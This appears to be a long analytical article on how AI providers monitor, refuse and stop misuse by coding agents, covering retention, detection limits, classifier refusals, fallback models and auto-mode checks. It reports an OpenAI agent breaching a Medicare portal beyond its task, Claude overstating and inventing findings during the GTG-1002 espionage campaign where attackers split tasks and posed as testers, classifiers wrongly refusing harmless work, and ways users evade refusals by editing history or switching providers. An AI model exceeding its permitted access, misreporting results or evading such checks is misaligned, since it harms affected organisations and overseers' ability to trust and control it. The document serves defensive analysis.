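Thirty days of requests from a company's coding agents can contain a large part of its software. If ten developers each had an agent that opened 40 files a day, the agents would open files 8,400 times over 21 working days. Many of those would be repeats, but if the project had a few thousand files, the stored requests could include most of them. They could also include internal web addresses, test data and passwords that appeared in command output. Anyone who broke into the provider's stored requests could copy the code without entering the company's network.

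Factory, which builds coding agents, makes a similar point in Anthropic's announcement, calling code and data some of its customers' most valuable intellectual property. Anthropic chose that statement to promote EFS, but the concern is reasonable because even a trustworthy provider can have a security breach, and a customer may have promised its own clients that nobody else would hold their data.

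If the provider deletes every request immediately and discovers an attack a week later, it can't check what else a stolen key was used for or whether an agent had already ignored the same instruction. It may also have deleted the approval that would clear an innocent customer.

Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, including cases with stolen customer credentials, but its September announcement doesn't specify how many of these cases it could find only by comparing stored requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) observes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a meaningful period without explaining why that should be 30 days. The announcement also didn't specify how long a window EFS would analyse. With 30 days of stored requests, Anthropic can't connect today's request with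 one from two months ago unless an earlier flag preserved the older one.

Keeping the data with the customer deals with much of the confidentiality problem and may also improve the reviews. If an agent uploads a file containing a key, a bank's security team can ask the developer about it, check whether the destination belongs to the bank and replace the key. A reviewer at Anthropic would have only the conversation. But the customer has to provide staff to read the alerts and investigate them, or the alerts will achieve little.

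The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key or an agent that exceeds its instructions. If the customer is responsible for the misuse, the full alert goes to the organisation with the least reason to act on it. OpenAI says it can still use its limited signal to decide on enforcement, and Anthropic also receives an alert. But either company would have to decide whether to restrict a paying customer without reading the conversation that caused the alert.

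Separate storage also makes it harder to connect events at different customers. If an attacker used keys stolen from four companies, each company's storage would contain part of the activity. Anthropic might receive four alerts and have to work out, without the conversation text, that they were about the same attacker. Anthropic says in its announcement that effective detection needs data from across accounts, but doesn't describe how EFS would compare conversations held by different customers.

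## What can be inferred from a partial transcript

If the provider has kept every request from a session and put them in the right order, a reviewer can read the whole visible transcript, meaning everything about the session that reached the provider through model requests and responses. A reviewer who sees that the agent copied an API key into `notes.txt` at step 20, and that the file was uploaded at step 70, still has to work out whether anyone did anything wrong.

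### Four questions about one upload

Suppose the user had written, "Put my notes on the team's file server." The model responded with this command, which sends the file to a web address:

```sh
curl --upload-file notes.txt https://files.example.com/shop/notes.txt
```

The tool result was `Saved notes.txt`.

The provider can see the user's request but can't determine its purpose from the wording alone. The user may have forgotten that the notes contained a key, or may have called the file "my notes" to hide from the model that the key was stolen.

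The provider can much more easily establish what the agent attempted, because its own model wrote the command. A hook could have changed the command afterwards, but that doesn't alter what the model attempted.

For what actually happened, the reviewer has only `Saved notes.txt`. This is probably true, but a practice server could return the same words.

The transcript contains the least information about who was harmed. That depends on whether the key still worked, who could read files on the server, and whether anyone used the key. The company that issued the key might be able to find out from its own logs.

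A provider doesn't need all four answers for every decision. If its rules forbid trying to steal keys, the attempt may be enough to justify closing an account. The provider needs some evidence that a break-in succeeded before it tells a company that an agent broke into its systems. Serious harm can also happen by accident, as when the tests in step 3 of the example session clear a live database.

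### Different histories with the same transcript

In that example, the provider could have received the same 20 lines whether or not the tests had deleted real orders. A detector that reads only the transcript, however capable, would then have to flag both sessions or neither.

In most cases, harmful sessions look suspicious more often than harmless ones, so the best a detector can do depends on how much the two groups overlap.

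Let *P*(*t*) be the probability that a harmless session produces the transcript *t*, and *Q*(*t*) the probability that a harmful session produces it. Suppose a detector flags every transcript in some set *A*. Its detection rate *D* is the share of harmful sessions it flags, and its false-alarm rate *F* (the false-positive rate) is the share of harmless sessions it flags. The difference between them is:

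*D* − *F* = the sum of *Q*(*t*) − *P*(*t*) over all transcripts *t* in *A*

Adding a transcript to *A* raises this sum only if harmful sessions produce that transcript more often than harmless ones. The sum is therefore largest when *A* contains exactly the transcripts for which *Q*(*t*) is greater than *P*(*t*). This maximum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no transcript in common. A detector that decides some cases at random can't exceed it either, because its result is an average of the results of detectors that don't use randomness.

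The table below applies this to three kinds of transcript. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any provider.

| How the transcript looks | Harmless sessions | Harmful sessions | Harmful minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Ambiguous | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.21 |
| Explicit | 0.01 | 0.30 | +0.29 |

The two positive differences add up to 0.50, so no detector can have a detection rate more than 50 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. A detector reaches this limit by flagging both ambiguous and explicit transcripts, which catches 60% of harmful sessions and flags 10% of harmless ones. The other 40% of harmful sessions look clean, and a better classifier wouldn't help with them unless it could distinguish them from harmless sessions that also look clean.

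Losing information can lower the limit but never raise it. For example, if truncation removes the details that made some transcripts ambiguous, those transcripts now look clean. Only the explicit ones stand out, and the limit falls from 0.50 to 0.29.

More information can help a provider distinguish harmful sessions from harmless ones. For example, if the provider can link two sessions to the same user, it can judge them as a pair. Suppose the sessions are independent and either both harmless or both harmful. If the provider flagged every pair with at least one transcript that isn't clean, it would flag 84% of harmful pairs and 19% of harmless ones, a difference of 65 percentage points.

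The limit also depends on what attackers do. If they learned to make all their explicit sessions look clean, 70% of harmful sessions would look clean and the other 30% would look ambiguous. The limit would then drop to 0.21. A provider that measured its detector on last year's attacks could therefore overestimate how well the detector works now.

### When misuse is rare

Subtracting one rate from the other gives equal weight to a percentage point of missed attacks and a percentage point of false alarms. But if nearly all sessions are harmless, a percentage point of false alarms involves far more sessions, and the provider's reviewers have to check them.

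In another illustrative example, 100 of one million sessions are harmful. A detector catches 80% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | About 5,000 | About 994,900 | 999,900 |

Of roughly 5,080 flagged sessions, 80 (1.6%) are harmful. If each session took 15 minutes to review, one person would need 1,270 hours, or about 32 working weeks, to review them all. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.008%.

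This detector is also far better than any possible in the first example. Its two rates differ by 79.5 percentage points, while the limit there was 50. If the same million sessions followed the first example's probabilities, flagging both ambiguous and explicit transcripts would catch 60 harmful sessions, along with about 100,000 harmless ones. Flagging only explicit transcripts would catch 30 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. The second rule is further from the theoretical limit, but a provider with a small review team might well prefer it.

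A second check can reduce the number of flagged sessions. Suppose a more expensive model reads the 5,080 flagged sessions, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and rejects 98% of the harmless ones. That leaves 72 harmful and 100 harmless sessions, which people could review. But if both models read the same transcript, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes. It also can't catch the 20 harmful sessions that the first model missed, because it reads only flagged sessions.

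A false alarm can harm the user as well as waste a reviewer's time. Closing 5,000 innocent accounts to stop 80 harmful ones would be hard to defend, but asking those 5,000 users to confirm an upload might be acceptable.

### Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls

The same difficulty affects attempts to measure what agents do. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, 0.8% of tool calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The study's example is sending an email to a customer.

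Claude assigned the labels and could choose an answer such as "not inferable" when the context didn't settle the question. The researchers compared Claude's labels with internal data where they could, but they couldn't read the underlying customer data because of privacy rules.

Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand and found that when Claude judged that no human was involved in a call, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate that humans were involved in 73% of calls as an upper bound. The study's main text gives no comparable result for irreversibility, and the validation details are in an appendix.

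Because this category is so small, even a low error rate could greatly distort the count. If Claude hypothetically labelled 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, those errors would account for about 5,000 of the 8,000 labels. Claude could also miss irreversible actions, which would lower the count, for example if a call ran a script that deleted files but had a name unrelated to deletion.

Even perfect labels wouldn't distinguish tests from real actions, as with the cryptocurrency trades in the same study. So the 0.8% is best understood as the share of calls that would be irreversible if they did what they appeared to do.

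The study also leaves out any group of similar actions that involves too few tool calls or customers. This protects customers' privacy, but a form of misuse practised by only one customer wouldn't appear in the results. The study's reassuring averages describe broad patterns of use and are weak evidence about rare attackers.

Anthropic has firmer evidence for some other findings because it can measure them without judging what a command did. For example, it measured the length of turns in Claude Code, meaning how long Claude worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one in 1,000 turns exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

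Anthropic could also count how often users let every action run without approving it. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did it in more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users watching the agent and stepping in when needed, but acknowledges that they may have been giving Claude harder tasks, which would also need more human input. The timings and counts don't establish which explanation is right, and they can't show whether someone was watching the screen when the agent ran uninterrupted for 45 minutes.

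On the public API, Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude's tendency to see human involvement where there was none affects both figures.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002.

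The attackers built software that divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to Claude subagents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences. Their software tracked the whole attack and combined results from different sessions, so no single conversation had to contain the full plan.

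This made the users' stated request a poor guide to what they were doing. Security firms ask Claude to look for weaknesses, and a genuine test could begin with the same words and commands. Anthropic reports that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection.

At its peak, the attackers' traffic included thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. Much more data went into the model than text came out, which Anthropic took as evidence that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person to read. Anthropic concluded from the volume, speed and pattern of activity that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

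In one of its examples, Claude scanned the target, found a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf, wrote code to exploit it and explored the internal systems. This took one to four hours. A human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another example, Claude used stolen credentials to enter a database, copied account details, created a hidden account and sorted the data by its intelligence value. This took two to six hours, with five to twenty minutes of human work.

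The speed of the requests is good evidence that nobody was typing each one. It doesn't by itself show how much Claude decided, since an ordinary script can also send several requests per second. The tool calls are better evidence of that because Claude wrote them. But Anthropic couldn't time work that people did elsewhere, such as building the attack software, choosing targets or checking Claude's findings. The 80 to 90% figure is therefore more convincing as a description of the work inside the Claude sessions than of the whole campaign.

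After detecting the operation, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it, using Claude extensively to analyse the data. It closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities. The report gives no start date for the campaign and describes the attackers only as avoiding detection for long enough to launch it, so it isn't clear how long they had been active before Anthropic noticed them. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and begun prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

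Successful attacks were harder to establish than attempted ones. Anthropic validated "a handful" of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets but did not explain how. Other attacks may also have succeeded without Anthropic being able to confirm it.

Claude frequently overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check its results. An investigator reading the transcripts would have to do the same, because counting every theft Claude reported would make the campaign look more successful than it was.

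Some tool results could offer better evidence. The attackers used callback systems, in which a successful exploit makes the target's server contact a waiting machine. A recorded callback is more persuasive than a claim by the model, although the record still reaches Anthropic through software the attackers control. The organisation that owns the server could look for the same connection in its own logs.

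Anthropic could see only the attackers' use of Claude. It reports evidence that they handed their access to other teams after collecting the intelligence they wanted. If those teams used other tools, the most damaging part of an intrusion could have happened without Anthropic receiving any requests.

Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses and file hashes) that defenders can search for in their own systems. He also thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools the attackers used.

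The first objection is serious for anyone assessing the report, which names no victims and doesn't give the evidence for blaming a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic says it shared information with affected organisations and industry partners, so it may have had good reasons for leaving details out of a public document. Outsiders still have to take its word for the attribution, the number of intrusions and Claude's share of the work. The second objection conflicts less with Anthropic's account, which also describes the tools as standard. Anthropic is concerned that a group needs little technical innovation to combine such tools with a capable model.

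### The Medicare portal and the unread records

An agent can also leave evidence in a provider's records that nobody looks at for months. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's own agents gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI took almost two months to find this in its records and almost another month to tell the Australian government.

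Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. At around 4 or 5 am Australian eastern time on June 19, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal, run by Services Australia, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password.

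OpenAI was running this experimental model for internal training and evaluation, without all the safeguards of its public products. It was therefore in a much better position to know what happened than the provider of a coding agent on a customer's laptop, who depends on the customer's client to report it.

TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* puts the amount of OpenAI's records under review at 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. OpenAI could later describe how the agent read parts of program files, listed files on the server, and created a small test file and read it back. The records therefore probably included the agent's commands and at least some of the server's replies. OpenAI could have given that description without a complete recording of network traffic, so the description doesn't establish that it had one.

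In June, OpenAI had no review that picked out this run. It began looking back through earlier training and evaluation only after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by August 12, 54 days after the access, following a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

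OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify Services Australia, and did so by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

Services Australia hadn't found the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the government would also investigate why its systems had missed it.

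OpenAI's accounts of what the agent took also differ. In its September 10 email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". But in a later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it said the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI may have found more as the review went on, or it may have used "credentials" to mean different things. In both accounts, it said the review found no access to patients' records.

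The same statement describes other cases in which the records were enough to answer some questions but not others. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents tried to get around access controls and failed, and the data they did download appears to have been public. At an agency in Victoria, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information should have been accessible, because this depends on the agency's policies. A complete record of the agents' commands wouldn't contain those policies.

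Finding these cases is slow even with a large budget. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on the review and working backwards "month by month". OpenAI is using AI to search for changes to websites, password-related actions and access to sensitive credentials. With so many runs, false alarms are unavoidable. A search that wrongly flagged only one harmless run in 100,000 would still flag about 10,000 in a billion.

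By early October, OpenAI had contacted more than 100 organisations. This isn't a count of successful break-ins, because OpenAI says it prefers to notify an organisation even when it can't tell whether the information was meant to be public. The organisation can then check its own systems and decide whether it was.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing a report in the Guardian, says that during the review, OpenAI discovered on September 29 that its agents had accessed non-public historical bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June. OpenAI informed the state after a 48-hour review. The discovery came at least 91 days after the access, so a provider that deleted its records after 30 days would no longer have had the evidence.

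Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). How reassuring this is depends on how likely the review was to catch such an interaction if one had occurred. Suppose, again only for illustration, that someone had estimated a 10% chance of one before the review. If the review had an 80% chance of catching it, finding nothing would lower that estimate to about 2%. With only a 20% chance of catching it, the estimate would fall to about 8%.

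## What refusing the next response can and cannot stop

OpenAI found its agents' intrusions in Australia weeks or months after they happened, but a provider can sometimes act much sooner. A local agent needs a new response from the model before each step, so the provider can stop it by declining to give one. This doesn't require any access to the user's machine, and it can't reverse anything that has already happened there. (Approval classifiers and client settings can also block a command after the model has written it.)

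### Refusals by the model and by a classifier

The model itself can refuse by writing an ordinary message, such as "I won't help copy these passwords". If the message comes without a tool call, the agent loop stops. The model can also decline one action and still help, for example by suggesting a safer method or writing a command that shuts down a process it started earlier. But a user can try to persuade it to comply, as the GTG-1002 attackers did when they told Claude that they worked for security firms.

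Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that work alongside the model. If a classifier flags the request, the server can end the response before the client receives any of it, so the client has no tool call to run.

A classifier can also interrupt a response midway. The server streams text while the model is still writing, so the client may already have part of the response. It can't run half a tool call, but one response can contain several calls. Suppose the model writes an edit followed by a test run, and the classifier interrupts while the model is writing the second call. The client then has the complete edit, and some clients might already have made it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard all the partial output, but this prevents the edit only if the client waits for the response to finish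 before running any calls.

When a connection or server failure cuts off a response, Claude Code instead keeps any finished tool calls and runs them, according to Anthropic. It doesn't request the whole response again, because that could run the same commands twice. Anthropic doesn't give this rule for refusals.

### What a refusal looks like

Here is a shortened refusal in the format of Anthropic's API, with invented values:

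```json
{
  "role": "assistant",
  "model": "claude-fable-5-1",
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "category": "cyber",
    "explanation": "Possible malware development."
  },
  "content": [],
  "usage": {"output_tokens": 0, "input_tokens": 9800}
}
```

The `content` list is empty because the classifier acted before any output. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when the model itself refuses, the client gets a standard text response instead. Software that looks only for `stop_reason: "refusal"` will therefore miss the model's own refusals.

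The `category` field can have five values, or none if the refusal doesn't fit a category:

| Category | What the classifier suspects | Does Anthropic charge if it refuses before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Help with malware, exploits or similar harm | No |
| `bio` | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing a competing AI model | Yes |
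| `reasoning_extraction` | An attempt to make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Something else that the usage policy covers | No |

None of these describes an agent that clears the wrong database by mistake. A classifier trained to find malware would probably allow `npm test`, even if the tests were about to delete real orders. The model is more likely to detect the accident, if some sign of it appears in the conversation.

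### Refusals in the example session

The example session has six requests, so the provider has six chances to refuse. The table assumes that the provider refuses before sending any output and that nobody continues the work another way.

| Response the provider refuses | What has already happened | What the refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | The whole session |
| Second | The client has read `package.json` | The installation and everything after it |
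| Third | npm has installed the packages and run any install scripts | The tests, the edit and the development server |
| Fourth | The tests have run, along with any changes they made | The edit and the development server |
| Fifth | The corrected code is on the disk | The development server |
| Sixth | The development server is running | The closing message |

Refusing works best when the evidence is in the tool call. Suppose that in step 4 the model writes code that sends customers' card numbers to an outside server. If the provider withholds the tool call, the client never makes the edit.

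When the evidence of harm is in a step's result, the provider receives it only after the step has run. Suppose an install script in step 2 uploads the developer's keys to another server and then fails, so npm prints the script's output. The provider receives that output in the third request. It can refuse the third response, which stops the agent from running the tests, but whoever runs the other server already has the keys. The refusal would also withhold any advice the model might have given, such as to replace the keys immediately.

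The provider can't interrupt a command that is already running. If a test run takes half an hour and the provider learns after one minute that someone is using a stolen account, it can't refuse anything until the next request arrives. A model can also combine steps into one command, such as `npm install && npm test && npm run deploy`. The provider then has one chance to refuse instead of three, and a warning printed during the installation reaches it only after the deployment.

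Background processes keep running whatever the provider does. Stopping the development server would take another command, and if the provider refuses the sixth response, the model can't write that command.

### Retrying on a fallback model

A classifier refusal often doesn't stop Claude Code. By default, the client resends the request to a different model, the fallback, and shows a notice. Anthropic's *Model configuration* says that flagged requests to Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8 if they concern cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if they concern biology. Some refused requests have no fallback, including biology requests to Opus 5.

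Switching to a fallback model makes sense when the danger comes from what the stronger model can do. The fallback model is less capable and may also refuse, because it has its own safeguards. But switching does little about an agent that is deleting the wrong files, since a weaker model can delete them just as easily.

In *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Heloir Yan points out that step 214 of a long software migration might come from a different model than the first 213 steps. Yan describes this as a change for that one step. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stays on the fallback model until the user switches back, so the change could affect the rest of the migration.

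Developers who build their own agents have to turn fallback on. Anthropic's server-side version records which model accepted the request and sends later turns straight to that model for about an hour, which avoids paying for an attempt that the classifier would probably refuse again. The server stores a hash of the beginning of the conversation, not its text. Compaction changes that beginning, so the hash probably wouldn't match afterwards, and the conversation might return to the original model. If the summary had also left out the text that caused the refusal, the classifier might then allow the conversation to continue.

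Fallback can also cause a tool call to run twice. When a classifier interrupts a streamed response, the fallback model continues from the first model's text but doesn't receive its tool calls. Anthropic tells developers to drop those calls from the history too. If a client has already run one, the conversation contains no record of it, so the fallback model might write the same command again. A repeated file edit would probably fail because the text it replaces is already gone, but a repeated refund command might refund a customer twice.

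### Making repeated attempts expensive

To discourage people from trying to get past its safeguards at scale, Anthropic charges for some refusals. If someone sent 300 variations of a biology request, each with 100,000 tokens of history, and the classifier refused all of them before any output, Anthropic would bill that person for 30 million input tokens.

For a cybersecurity request, the same 300 refusals would cost nothing, although each would count towards the account's rate limit. Anthropic says it charges for such refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives. The deterrent therefore doesn't cover cybersecurity misuse, the kind people most often associate with coding agents. However, if a classifier acts midway through a response, Anthropic charges for the input and the partial output in every category.

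Switching models adds a cost because the fallback model can't use the first model's prompt cache. Anthropic offsets this with a credit. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, as it stood in June 2026, requires Amazon Bedrock customers to redeem the credit within five minutes and resend the same instructions, messages and tools to an approved fallback model, so a person who rewords the request gets no credit.

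### OpenAI's checks and verified access

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model for which OpenAI rerouted some Codex requests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was adding safeguards as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI initially applied these checks to whole accounts and planned to apply them to individual requests in most cases.

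By June, Codex had a slower check for some requests to GPT-5.6. OpenAI would hold the response while an automated system examined it, then either let it continue or show the message "This content can't be shown". The user could instead retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but Codex wouldn't switch silently. If an account had recently sent many risky-looking requests, OpenAI could temporarily check all its requests to the larger GPT-5.6 models, regardless of subject. Harmless requests that passed the check were only delayed.

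OpenAI also reduces refusals for people it has verified, through a programme called Daybreak. Individual applicants need a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key protecting their account. Once approved, they can use Daybreak in Codex CLI. The first level, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while GPT-6 Astra requires the higher level, Daybreak Red. OpenAI can still block, slow or reroute requests from approved users. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program, though the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the program doesn't yet include Opus 5.5.

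The provider learns from verification who is responsible for a security test, which it can't establish from the transcript. Verification doesn't show whether the target's owner agreed to the test, so the provider still has to take the user's word for that.

### Continuing without the provider

After a refusal, the user still has the project, including the agent's changes, and usually the conversation history. The simplest way to continue is to type the next command by hand. For example, a user at step 5 of the example session could start the development server without a model.

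The user can also edit the history before the client resends it. Anthropic warns that refusals will continue until the developer removes or rephrases whatever caused the first one. Editing helps someone whose harmless request set off a classifier, but it also helps an attacker working out which words to avoid.

Another option is to point Codex at a different company's model. Claude Code's `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting also changes where it sends requests. The new model could receive the readable messages, tool calls and results from the old session. It couldn't read OpenAI's encrypted reasoning or compaction items, so a session that had gone through compaction would lose more. A new agent could recover much of what it needed by reading the project's files, as it would at the start of any task.

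The first provider's refusal therefore denies the user only what its model can do better than the alternatives. That may be very little for ordinary commands, but when an attack depends on finding a new flaw in well-protected software, the difference between models could determine whether it works. The new provider may also refuse, and if it receives the whole history, it will have the same evidence the first provider had.

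### Rate limits, suspensions and withdrawals

A provider can also act against an account or a whole model.

| Measure | What it affects | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One response | The session, if the user changes the request or the model |
| Rate limit | How fast an account can send requests | The same work, more slowly |
| Account suspension | Every session on the account | Work through other accounts or providers |
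| Model withdrawal | Everyone who uses the model | Work with other models |

Rate limits mainly affect work that needs many requests. A limit of one request every ten seconds would have stretched 1,000 of the GTG-1002 attackers' requests to almost three hours, but it would hardly have delayed a single command that deleted a database. Claude Code automatically retries up to ten times after a temporary rate limit, waiting longer each time, so an agent may continue without anyone noticing the delay.

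Suspension is more decisive than refusing a response, but it can affect innocent people. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its API but not Codex, says that OpenAI may temporarily remove access to its most capable cyber models after enough suspicious activity. If a customer gives each user a safety identifier, OpenAI may remove access only for the user involved, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. The page mentions a seven-day period and an appeal for customers who need access sooner.

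For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests and can do so midway through a response. It doesn't explain why, but a provider that can't review earlier requests has more reason to act on each one as it arrives.

A suspension also can't remove what an attacker has left behind. For example, the hidden account that Claude created in a GTG-1002 victim's database would have kept working until someone removed it.

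Withdrawing a model is the broadest measure. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable the models "abruptly", while its other models stayed available. Any agent in the middle of a task on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model, even if the task was harmless.

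The order followed a discovery by Amazon researchers rather than misuse in a particular session. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers, who could have used the other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding this, although it says government researchers who tested its safeguards also considered them very strong.

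Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### When a classifier is wrong

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this a safety margin and says the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

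The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that, according to Anthropic, the safeguards act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average can hide large differences between users. The article also reports that Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, complained that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session he had in Claude Code, including one in which he had typed only "hello!".

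Anthropic explains that the instructions and Git status of a project about biology or security can set off a classifier before the user asks for anything. Famulare said his example contained nothing from a project, so something else that Claude Code loads may have set off the classifier.

The classifiers also check files, web search results and other material that the model reads. In principle, someone who can edit a project file could plant text in it that makes a classifier stop the agent.

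The longer a session runs, the more likely it is to be interrupted by a mistaken refusal. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly refused, the chance of at least one mistaken refusal would be about 2% in a session of 20 requests and about 26% in a session of 300. Real requests aren't independent, because the agent resends the session history each time and most of the text stays the same. A session that has passed many checks may therefore face a lower risk than this calculation gives, until the agent opens a file that a classifier flags.

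A mistaken refusal can do the most damage in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent has taken the developer's shop offline to reorganise its database and has moved half the orders when a classifier wrongly flags the next request and the provider refuses it. If nothing else happens, the shop stays offline with its orders split between two tables. If the provider had refused the first request instead, the developer would have lost only some time.

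Let *p* be the probability that the work is harmful, *H* the harm that a refusal would still prevent, and *C* the cost of refusing harmless work. Refusing does more good than harm on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when:

*p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*)

At the start of a session, *H* might be 99 and *C* might be 1, so the provider should refuse if *p* is above 1%. Later, if most of the harm has already happened, *H* might be only 4, and the threshold would rise to 20%. If stopping at that point would also leave a shop offline, *C* might be 16, and the threshold would rise to 80%. The provider usually has more evidence late in a session, but by then a refusal can prevent less harm and may cause more.

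A fallback model can reduce *C* by finishing the job. Opus 4.8 would have the earlier tool calls and results but not Fable's reasoning, so it might lack the reason for moving the orders in a particular sequence.

Users can also set Claude Code to ask before it switches models. In non-interactive mode, nobody can answer, so the turn ends with the refusal. A subagent with the same setting fails, and the main agent receives the error and decides what to do about the unfinished work.

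An automated job may not report a refusal as a problem, because Anthropic's API returns it with the same status code as a successful response. A company that monitors only for error codes won't notice it. If the agent were reorganising the shop's database overnight, the developer might learn about the refusal from a customer the next morning.

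## How proposed commands are checked before they run

A provider can stop a local agent in real time by refusing the next response or by having tool calls checked before they run. After the model writes a tool call, the client can have an approval classifier decide whether to allow it. Claude Code does this in auto mode, and Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Unlike a refusal, this check works only if the client enforces the classifier's decision.

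### From permission prompts to auto mode

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve most commands and file edits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users are more critical of Claude's plans for whole tasks, and reject 39% of them. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, a mode that removes nearly all approval requests.

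Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March as a research preview on the Team plan. On August 14, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Since client version 2.1.283, it has been the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, including sessions that reach Claude through a cloud company. Non-interactive runs still start in Manual mode, which denies any call that needs approval unless the user has set up something to approve it.

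### Which actions reach the classifier

In auto mode, the client puts each tool call through a fixed sequence of checks. It starts with the user's permission rules, which can allow an action, block it or require the user's approval. Auto mode ignores rules that would let almost any code run, such as one that allows every command beginning with `python`. Narrower rules, such as one that allows `npm test`, still apply.

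The client then approves read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder without running the classifier. It makes exceptions for sensitive locations, such as Git's own folder and shell startup files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web fetches.

With no permission rules, the example session would go like this:

| Step | Does the classifier review it? | What the classifier has to go on |
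|---|---|---|
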